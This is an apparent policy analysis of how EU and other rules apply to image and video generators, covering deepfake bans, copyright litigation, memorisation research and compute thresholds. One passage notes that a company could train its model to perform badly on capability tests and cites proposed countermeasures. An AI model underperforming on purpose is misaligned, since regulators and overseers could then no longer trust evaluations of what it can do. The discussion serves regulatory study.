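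The grace period for existing systems, which ended on 2 December, covered only the marks, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Marks could help platforms find generated images automatically and help investigators trace them. They are of little use against someone who runs an open model privately, because that person can choose software that adds no mark. Fraudsters won't label their forgeries either. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because everyone who receives the picture still sees her naked. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in December that transparency about such content was far from enough.

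### The bans that apply from December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It has also prohibited systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except for uses that national law permits, such as police investigations and safety testing.

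If a provider did not intend its system to make such material, the ban applies only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental results do not count. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's regulation, the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse, including abuse by users who try to get round them. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish depictions or edits that only brighten an existing picture or change its background.

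The reference to "significant technical modification" matters most for open models. If a base model makes sexual images of a real person only after someone has adapted it, its developer could argue that the adaptation is such a modification. The argument is weaker if a user only has to download a ready-made variant and load it alongside the base model.

The makers of the variants might escape the ban for other reasons. The ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model normally becomes part of a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Act also defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if free, and some people share variants only as a hobby. Many of the models that Hawkins and colleagues found could therefore fall outside the ban, although they are plainly among the tools it is meant to stop.

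Private users are another gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(10) still exempts people from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for "a purely personal non-professional activity", although The Journal says that the ban applies to anyone who uses such apps to make this material. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may well fall under that exemption. Criminal law has to cover such cases, and according to EUobserver, a 2024 directive requires EU countries to criminalise making and sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images quickly.

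| Case | Does the ban apply? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify app that a small company built on another developer's open model | Yes, because of its purpose | National authorities |
| Chatbot integrated into a very large platform | Yes, if abuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | The AI Office; the Commission under the DSA |
| Variant that a hobbyist shares free of charge | Uncertain | Authorities could also press the hosting site |
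| Person who makes a sexual deepfake for private reasons | Probably not | Police, where national law makes it a crime |

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

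On the first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevent nudify apps from spreading through their services. Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* points out that a request for information doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. The Commission directed its request at companies that help people find the apps, regardless of which model each app uses.

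Critics disagree about whether the bans were needed. Vergnolle suggests that vigorous enforcement of existing law might achieve more, and the DSA already covered X's failure to assess Grok's risks. But the DSA puts its strictest duties on very large services, whereas the AI Act's bans also apply to a nudify company with a few thousand customers. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal within the EU.

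The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could considerably affect open models by explaining what counts as a significant technical modification and whether a downloadable variant is an AI system.

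## Copyright and training data

Copyright holders make two main claims against the developers of image and video generators: that the developer copied their works to train the model, and that the model's output reproduces a protected picture or character. Either claim can succeed without the other. A company that trains on a million unlicensed photographs has copied all of them, even if its model never reproduces one. Even a model trained only on licensed photographs may draw a protected character, because the character appeared on posters and T-shirts in some of them.

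### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which owns a large archive of photographs and film, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025 was the UK's first on generative AI and copyright, according to *High Court decision on the Getty Images* (Wilkins, 2025). The court did not decide whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful.

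Copyright is territorial, so Getty had to show that the copying took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but its witnesses said all the training ran on servers abroad. Getty dropped the training claim at the end of the trial. It also dropped its claim about outputs, saying Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about.

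Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she held that the model was not one, because its weights "do not store" any of Getty's works and never have.

Getty won only on trade marks, for a limited number of generated pictures that carried its watermarks. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the court held Stability responsible for those pictures, not the users who wrote the prompts. Developers can expect claimants to apply the same reasoning to protected characters, although copyright has its own rules on who is liable.

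In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). She refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark finding (Montagnon, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November 2026. The Court of Appeal will not decide whether the training was lawful, because Getty withdrew that claim.

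A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of what a model contains. It held that OpenAI's language models had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs, because users could get them back with simple prompts. The two courts applied different laws and also had different evidence, since Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs.

### The Hollywood cases

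Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a Californian company with a popular image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it in September. The studios claim that Midjourney infringed their copyrights both by training on their works and by generating images that copy their characters. In the United States, the main defence to the training claim is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The court has not yet decided whether fair use covers Midjourney's training.

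Most of the argument in 2026 was about Midjourney's responsibility for what its users make. In July, Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the claims that it contributed to users' infringement, relying on a Supreme Court decision from that year about the internet provider Cox Communications (Lidgett, 2026, *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims*). The studios replied that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

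At a hearing on 23 November, the judge said he was inclined to let the studios pursue this theory (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*). He doubted that the written claims alone were enough for him to resolve a dispute about how Midjourney's public gallery works. If he lets the claim continue, the studios will still have to prove it.

The studios' lawyers will soon know much more about Midjourney's training data than the public does. On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved a procedure, agreed by both sides, for Midjourney to hand it over. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) explains that Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used for versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the lawyers control.

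Two American cases about text suggest that the court may give great weight to how Midjourney obtained its training pictures and whether its output competes with the studios' own. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But the tool was not generative, and the court said it was not deciding the wider question, according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, a judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) reports that the court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July.

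The same three studios sued the Chinese company MiniMax in September 2025 over its video generator Hailuo, which MiniMax had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". They accused the company of copying their films for training and of generating their characters on request. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes another suit over training data, brought by Evox Productions, which photographs cars, against Stability AI, Runway and the art website DeviantArt.

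The disputes over Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 began outside court. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, users could generate protected characters unless the owner had opted out. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control, closer to an opt-in system. His promise addressed only the claim about outputs. In October, CODA, a Japanese trade body, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

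ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and clips of famous actors and characters spread quickly. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The letters and the promise do not establish that anyone broke the law.

### What diffusion models memorise

A model that has memorised a picture can generate a near-copy of it, which supports the output claim and may also support the argument that the model contains a copy. Carlini and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They chose the 350,000 most frequently duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in all. If many of the images for one caption were almost identical, the model had probably memorised something, so they compared those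 images with the original.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion by a strict automatic measure, and 109 when checked by eye. The strict count is about one in 3,700 of the captions tried, and those captions belonged to the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

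The judge's finding about Getty's photographs is compatible with this result. The version of Stable Diffusion that Carlini and colleagues tested had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million pictures. At two bytes per parameter, that leaves about 11 bytes per picture, far too few to store each one. A model can therefore have memorised a hundred pictures and contain no recoverable trace of nearly all the others. A claimant whose pictures were among the hundred would have a much better case than Getty had.

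It is harder to tell whether larger image models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Imagen, which had two billion parameters, on 500 unusual pictures and recovered three of them. With the same method, they recovered none of the 10,000 they tried from the smaller Stable Diffusion. But the two models had different training data and designs, so size may not be the reason. The evidence is clearer for language models. Carlini and other researchers compared models of different sizes trained on the same text, and the larger ones reproduced more of it.

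Captions, as well as duplicate images, affect how often a model copies its training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli et al., 2023) reports that copying was common in models trained with captions and often absent in models trained without them. A distinctive caption seems to lead the model to one particular picture. Varying the captions during training reduced the copying.

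In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training time and dataset size by training small models on face photograph sets of different sizes. The models learned to generate good new faces after about the same number of training steps, regardless of how many photographs they had. They began to copy the photographs later, after a number of steps that grew in proportion to the size of the set. Doubling both the training steps and the photographs would therefore leave a model about as far from memorising as before, while doubling the steps alone would bring it closer. Large video generators may behave differently because their training data contain many duplicates and detailed captions.

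These studies looked for copies of particular pictures, but the studios can win without showing that a generator copied one. A generator trained on thousands of images of Darth Vader may learn to draw him in a new pose without memorising any of them. Removing duplicate files wouldn't prevent this, because the images are all different.

### Whether copyright exposure grows with compute

A company's exposure to copyright claims over training grows mainly with the number of protected works it copied and also depends on how it obtained them. Training for ten passes over the same pictures instead of one uses ten times as much compute but copies no additional works. Training at higher resolution also increases compute without adding works, as in the last main stage of Movie Gen's training, where Meta used more compute on fewer clips.

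Compute is more likely to matter for outputs, because training a larger model or making more passes on the same data can increase memorisation. But a company that uses extra compute to train on new and varied images may reduce the copying of individual works. A more capable generator may draw a character more accurately, but this matters little if a smaller one already draws a recognisable Darth Vader. As with sexual deepfakes, filters and the number of users probably matter more than compute.

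The known cases do not suggest that 10^25 FLOP is a useful dividing line. According to Stability's figures, the Stable Diffusion version that Carlini and colleagues tested took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours to train. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, that is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the 10^25 threshold and slightly below the lower threshold of 10^23.

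### Copyright duties below the upper threshold

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has opted out by reserving the rights. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether this exception to copyright covers training generative models.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court of Justice in a case about Google's chatbot and a Hungarian publisher's news articles, concludes that training a language model involves reproducing protected works. As Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains, Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception would generally allow this if the developer has lawful access to the works and their owners haven't opted out. In exceptional cases, the exception could still fail to apply if the training conflicted with the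 normal use of a work or unreasonably harmed its owner. A studio might argue that this includes training a generator that makes unlicensed films with its characters.

The opinion does not bind the Court, which may not rule on any of this soon. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* notes that Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles.

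The AI Act does not determine whether training infringes copyright, but it requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model, including open-source ones. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) explains that these requirements apply wherever the company trained the model. By contrast, Getty's training claim in London failed because the servers were abroad.

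Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice also promise to take proportionate technical measures to prevent their models' outputs from unlawfully copying training content. The only compute threshold for this commitment is the one for general-purpose models.

The public summary is much less detailed than the files Midjourney has to hand over. Under the Commission's template, a large company that collects data from the web lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. A photographer might learn that the company had collected pictures from a stock-photo site, but not whether it had used hers. If her website was small, it might not be on the list.

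Few developers had published even these limited summaries by early 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It assessed five summaries from other developers and judged four good enough, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus, which were made by small teams with far less money than those three companies. However, older models are still in their grace period.

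### The requests of August 2026

On 29 August 2026, more than 30 companies received requests from the AI Office about missing training summaries. The Office also asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, none of these companies had taken part in the Office's informal talks about compliance. If a company's answer is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

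The Commission has not named these companies, so it is not known whether any of them makes image or video generators. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which could mean ByteDance, MiniMax or Kling's owner, but could also mean developers of language models. Arab48 describes more than 30 replies about safety and security, while cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* attributes the requests to concerns about both copyright and security. The number of companies asked about copyright may therefore be smaller than Mondaq's account suggests.

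Copyright holders have no special right to start such an inquiry. The Act gives a formal right of complaint to businesses that build on a model, which photographers and film studios usually don't do. The AI Office also has a general complaint tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, which rights holders could try.

### What the systemic-risk level would add

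Classifying models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk would help copyright holders most when the models are open, because their providers would lose the exemption from technical documentation. This documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. However, it is not public, and providers of closed models must keep it regardless of classification.

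The duty to assess systemic risks is unlikely to add much copyright protection. Copyright infringement is not among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess. It could be classed as a risk to fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter protects intellectual property, but it would also have to be specific to the most advanced models. That is difficult to show when much smaller generators can draw the same characters. Adversarial testing might reveal memorised pictures, but the provider would have no clear duty to look for them or to tell their owners.

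Copyright holders would gain more from the copyright law changes the Commission is considering. A consultation that closed on 3 November 2026 asked about a central register of opt-outs, independent audits and a duty to disclose evidence in court, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). Another option is a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a work, linked to the existing transparency duties. Whatever the model's training compute, a photographer would then no longer have to prove that her pictures were in a dataset she can't see.

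## Ways to set thresholds for models that do not produce text

The European Commission could keep one compute threshold for every kind of model and still treat video generators sensibly, as long as exceeding it led only to a closer look at the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using compute this way in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. They had no models to sell, but Heim had already argued for governing AI through compute. He also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two works aren't independent.

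### One threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Training compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and the quantities were related in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. For video generators, loss seems to be a weaker predictor of the abilities that matter for risk. If the correlation between loss and those abilities were only 0.4, the correlation between compute and risk would fall to about 0.26.

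Heim and Koessler recommend compute because the better measures of risk are either much harder to estimate or unavailable before training. They rate eleven possible measures, from the number of parameters to actual harm. Only five are reliably available before development, and of those, compute is the only one they rate highly for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside verification. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. In 2024 they estimated that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, so a threshold at that level would spare most academic groups and small firms.

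Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would use it to trigger only light or reversible requirements, such as notification and testing. More demanding requirements would depend on the test results. The Digital Services Act's user threshold for very large platforms already works this way. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act mostly follows the same approach, since a company can contest its classification. They are less comfortable with the duties to reduce risks and secure the model, and want codes of practice to adjust these duties to the test results.

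A single threshold is also hard to evade by relabelling. If video generators had a higher limit, the developer of a natively multimodal model could present it as a video generator with strong language abilities. When every operation counts the same, the regulator doesn't have to decide what kind of model it is.

Heim and Koessler allow for different thresholds in different fields, however. For specialised models, they would ask whether compute predicts risk in that field and how many developers would exceed the threshold. The only field they discuss is biology. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. They were unsure that this made sense, because specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many developers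 could exceed a low limit, and because data quality matters more to what such tools can do.

The same questions apply to video generators. Compute is a much better predictor of visual quality than of risk, and nobody outside the companies that make these models knows how many exceed any given compute threshold.

### The critics and their interests

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers by the language model developer Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab. Cohere argues that compute doesn't determine capability, because better data, better designs and later fine-tuning can improve a model with little extra compute. It adds that capability doesn't determine risk, which also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model.

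As evidence, Cohere points to small language models that outperform much larger ones. Two of the efficient models it names are its own, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere also compares the models by number of parameters, but a small model trained on a lot of text may have used more compute than its size suggests. Cohere was also wrong to say that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. In the same month, Heim and Koessler counted one model officially reported above 10^25 and several more that were probably above it.

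Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real problems but misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They see it as a first filter, whose mistakes are acceptable because later tests can correct them. This is a good answer for language models but a weaker one for video generators, because the filter would misclassify nearly all of them for the same reason, which regulators know in advance. Each company would then have to make the same argument to the Commission.

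In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn come closest to an objection about modality. Both are lawyers at Cravath, an American firm that advises companies on AI. They point out that training on several types of data can take even more operations than training on text. A video model may therefore exceed a threshold because its training clips contain so many tokens, as in the high-resolution stage of Movie Gen's training, and not because it is more sophisticated.

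They also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold and release worse models. If a video company planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, the reducible loss would be only about 3% higher, assuming the exponent that Henighan and colleagues found for small video models still held. The company would therefore be tempted to stop early, but the resulting model would hardly be more dangerous than the one it had planned.

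Companies have mostly asked for a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls 10^25 "too blunt" and asks for 10^26. Its other requests would lighten the duties of companies that develop models or offer them through their own platforms. It still prefers compute to the two other simple measures it considers, the amount of data and the money invested.

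The same disagreement arose in California, whose law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the figure "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". Anthropic, a frontier model developer that could expect the law to apply to it, thought the figure acceptable as a start but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

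Erben and colleagues, who also favour 10^26 for the EU, want the threshold to identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. The amendments of July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would put the 2 × 10^25 FLOP video generator below the threshold, but perhaps not its successor. If the company quadrupled its compute each year, it would reach 10^26 in about 14 months.

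### A separate threshold for images and video

The Commission could instead set a separate threshold for models that mainly generate images or video. Annex XIII of the Act already mentions thresholds for each modality. The threshold could be higher than 10^25 if models learn less from visual data than from text, or lower if visual models become dangerous with less compute.

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest training run. Heim and Koessler, as well as Erben and colleagues, discuss a threshold that stays at a tenth of that run's compute. Movie Gen, the best-documented standalone video generator, used 1.2 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenth of that is 1.2 to 3.2 × 10^23, barely above the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. If a company has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP without disclosing it, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24, between six and 17 times as high. The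 regulator could require companies to report their undisclosed compute totals, but it would need those totals before it could set the threshold.

Another way is to find out how much compute a video generator needs to match a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP on some shared test. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, the threshold is

C* = C₀ × 10^((S − s) / g)

S is the language model's score, s is the score of a video generator trained with C₀ operations, and g is the number of points the generator gains from ten times as much compute. Suppose the language model scores 50 and a generator trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 30. The threshold is then 10^26 FLOP if g is 10, about 3 × 10^26 if g is 8, and 10^28 if g is 5.

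Such a small difference in g would be very hard to measure. Researchers would need several generators of the same design, with known training compute and no language model rewriting the prompts. The Rubik's Cube experiment met these conditions fairly well, but its models were tiny. The choice of test matters just as much, since a test of drawing and a test of arithmetic would give very different results.

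A regulator could also start from a particular harm and look for the smallest model that can cause it. For sexual deepfakes, that would put the threshold at roughly 10^23 FLOP or less, which would cover many small developers. For long, consistent footage of an invented event, no published compute figures exist to base a threshold on.

A separate threshold would be closer to a guess than 10^25 was, because there is little information about the compute used for today's leading video generators. It could be defended on the grounds that 10^25 was also a rough judgement about the leading models of its time, but lawmakers could at least use outside estimates of those models' compute.

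Lawmakers would also have to define a visual model. If they copied the American wording for biology, they would ask whether a company trained the model "primarily" on images and video. That test could be hard to apply to NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super. On the earlier estimates, about 35% of its training tokens were visual, including the tokens used to train the language model it inherited, while the visual share of its compute was between 35% and 65%, depending on the assumptions about attention. The Commission could reduce the problem by applying the visual threshold only to models that used less than, say, a tenth of their compute on language. Cosmos3-Super would then clearly fall under the general threshold.

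### Counting only language training

Under this rule, the threshold would remain at 10^25 FLOP, but a company would count only the compute it used to train on text, code and perhaps speech. This fits the Commission's view that language matters most. Almost none of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the video generator would count. For a natively multimodal model trained with the same total, nine tenths of it on language, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would count, so the model would remain above the threshold.

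However, the two kinds of training are hard to separate. A multimodal model may learn from a caption and a picture in the same step, adjusting the same parameters for both. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques from the count, partly because it is difficult to separate jobs that share a chip. A company could run the two kinds of training on separate chips, but not if it does both in the same step.

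A provider could still divide its total training compute by counting tokens, but regulators could then no longer check the result against a hardware estimate. A hardware estimate for the whole run would give only an upper limit on the compute used for the language part.

A developer may keep a language model's parameters fixed, or "frozen", while training it to work with an image generator. According to Erben and colleagues, each frozen parameter then takes about four operations per token instead of six. The rule would have to classify those operations either as language training, because a language model performs them, or as visual training, because their purpose is to improve pictures.

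The rule would also give companies a reason to disguise text as visual training data, for example by turning books into images of pages or videos of handwriting. Lawmakers could respond by counting any data that consists mainly of words, whatever its format. That would cover scanned books, but many ordinary videos contain speech, subtitles and signs, so companies would need a way to estimate how much of each clip is language.

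More fundamentally, language may not be the only route to dangerous abilities. It is probably the main one for chemistry or programming. But an action-conditioned world model learns how a scene responds to a robot's movements, and none of that training would count toward the threshold.

### Exempting visual models unless tests show otherwise

The Commission could exempt purely visual models from the presumption until they show certain capabilities in tests. The tests might cover planning a route, predicting the results of actions or keeping an invented event consistent across several camera views. The model would have to do these things without a language model planning the picture. Companies would not have to rebut the presumption, as they do now, unless their models showed these capabilities.

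Timing is a problem because a company can forecast its compute before training but can test a model only once it exists. Heim and Koessler also point out that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult. If a generator succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average, there is an 82% chance that it will fail all ten attempts in a test. A company could also choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against deliberate underperformance and an expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, but their benchmarks are for models that produce text.

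Most of these difficulties shrink if compute still triggers the tests. The company would notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP, as it does now, and would have to test the model with an agreed method. The remaining duties would begin only if the model met the test's threshold. This resembles what Heim and Koessler recommend for all models. Someone could still steal the unfinished model during training, before those duties began, so the Commission might want to keep the security duty from the start.

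The industry paper in the lobby register makes a similar-sounding proposal, a capability test as an *optional* alternative to compute. But a company would presumably choose the test only when it expected the result to exempt its model. An optional test could therefore correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks currently give companies little legal certainty, because leading models soon reach the maximum score and new tests replace the old ones.

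### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues propose a way to measure reach, already a criterion in Annex XIII. They define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Any company that offers models to enough people would report each month how many users had sent each model more than a set number of requests, whether through a website, an app or a programming interface. The Commission would add up the figures for each model across companies. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold of thousands of users to cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach might matter for systemic risk only once a model has millions of users.

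A popular image generator could qualify however little compute it used, which seems appropriate given the history of sexual deepfakes. But Röttger and colleagues designed the measure for a different danger, that the biases of language models will gradually influence millions of ordinary users. Deepfakes mainly harm people who never use the model. The study deliberately excludes people who only see a model's output, because otherwise every internet user would count.

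It also leaves out people who run a model on their own computers because it considers them too few to affect the total. For open image models, that could exclude much of the abuse. Röttger and colleagues reject download figures as a substitute because downloads don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Users of adapted versions also might not count toward the original, since the study counts each specific model separately. The variants that Hawkins and colleagues found averaged only a few hundred downloads each, far short of a million users.

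A regulator could partly fix these problems by counting images produced instead of users, and by adding each variant's images to its base model's total. Websites that run open models for their customers could report how many images they produce and which variants they use. Private use would still go uncounted, and the total would not show whether the images were advertisements or fake nudes.

Reach is also unknown until after release, which is too late to prevent severe and irreversible harm. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest using the number of users alongside compute, so that regulators notice both the most capable models and the most popular ones.

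### Rules on uses

The remaining option is to regulate how people use the model instead of the model itself. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, notes that the AI Act began this way, with rules based on context rather than on a particular technology (CERRE, 2025). Lawmakers added the compute thresholds after large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared. The Act's labelling duties and its ban on intimate deepfakes still follow the original approach.

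This works well when lawmakers know which use they want to prevent. A nudify service falls under the ban whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train. But lawmakers have to foresee the use. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, focuses on important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A video generator makes no such decisions, so the law would not apply to a company that released one capable of faking footage of a military attack.

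Use-based rules also depend on catching the user, and a foreign intelligence service that forges a video won't comply with them. Supporters of use-based rules can reply that a model rule wouldn't stop such a service either if it had its own generator or an open one. That is true of forgery, but the reply is less convincing for abilities that only a few companies' models have, where testing before release could prevent the harm altogether. Heim and Koessler would combine both kinds of rule. They would regulate uses such as hiring directly, apply copyright and privacy rules to all general-purpose models, and reserve compute thresholds for the few requirements aimed at large-scale harm.

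### Four models under each rule

Four invented models show where the rules differ:

- a video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with 200,000 users in the EU;
- an open image model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which people widely misuse on their own computers;
- a natively multimodal frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nine tenths of it on language, with 50 million users;
- a world model for robots trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on video and actions, which also accepts written descriptions and has 300 business customers.

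Counting mistakes requires deciding which models should have extra duties. The count below assumes that the open image model and the multimodal model should have some, but that the video generator should not have them automatically, because there is little evidence that its size makes it more dangerous. The count leaves out the world model because the evidence on it is too limited to decide.

| Rule | Video generator | Open image model | Multimodal model | World model | Wrongly caught | Missed |
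|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule: 10^25 for all | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught | 1 | 1 |
| Visual threshold of 10^26 | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught | 0 | 1 |
| Visual threshold of 10^24 | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught | 1 | 1 |
| Language training only | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught | 0 | 1 |
| Exemption unless tests show otherwise | Probably not caught | Not caught | Caught | Depends on the tests | 0 | 1 |
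| At least a million users | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught | 0 | 1 |
| Rules on uses | Only for deepfakes | Partly caught | Only for listed uses | Only in certain products | 0 | 1 |

No rule based on compute, tests or reach covers the open image model, not even the low threshold of 10^24 FLOP for visual models. Rules on uses can cover the services built on that model, but they would not require anyone to test the multimodal model for help with weapons or cyber-attacks, which is the most important thing to test it for.

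The totals depend on assumptions about which models should be covered. Someone who worries more about forged footage in a military crisis might want the large video generator covered. The present rule and the lower visual threshold would then make one mistake each, and the others would make two. If the world model should be covered as well, the higher visual threshold, the language count and the user count would each miss one more model.

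The higher visual threshold, the language count and the exemption give the same results for the first three models, but not for a mixed model such as Cosmos3-Super. Its language training used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP on the earlier estimate, so it would fall below the 10^25 threshold under the language count. The exemption wouldn't apply because the model also writes text, and its total compute would probably exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under the higher visual threshold, the result would depend on whether the Commission considered the model mainly visual.

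### The same video generator elsewhere

Neither California's nor New York's law would cover the 2 × 10^25 FLOP video generator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, five times the generator's total. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that a model must also be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The developer of a much larger video generator could therefore still dispute whether it was general enough, as in the EU. California's technology department must assess the definition by 1 January 2027.

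New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also uses a threshold of 10^26. The bill that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite also requires the compute to have cost more than $100 million. The video generator's compute would have cost about $25 million, at 40% utilisation and the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assume. The bill also covers models distilled from a model that exceeds both limits, so a fast video generator distilled from a very large one could fall under New York's rule. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, generally exclude the original model's compute from the distilled model's total.

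South Korea's AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties based on cumulative training compute, but a presidential decree sets the threshold, so the Act alone doesn't determine whether an image or video generator is covered.

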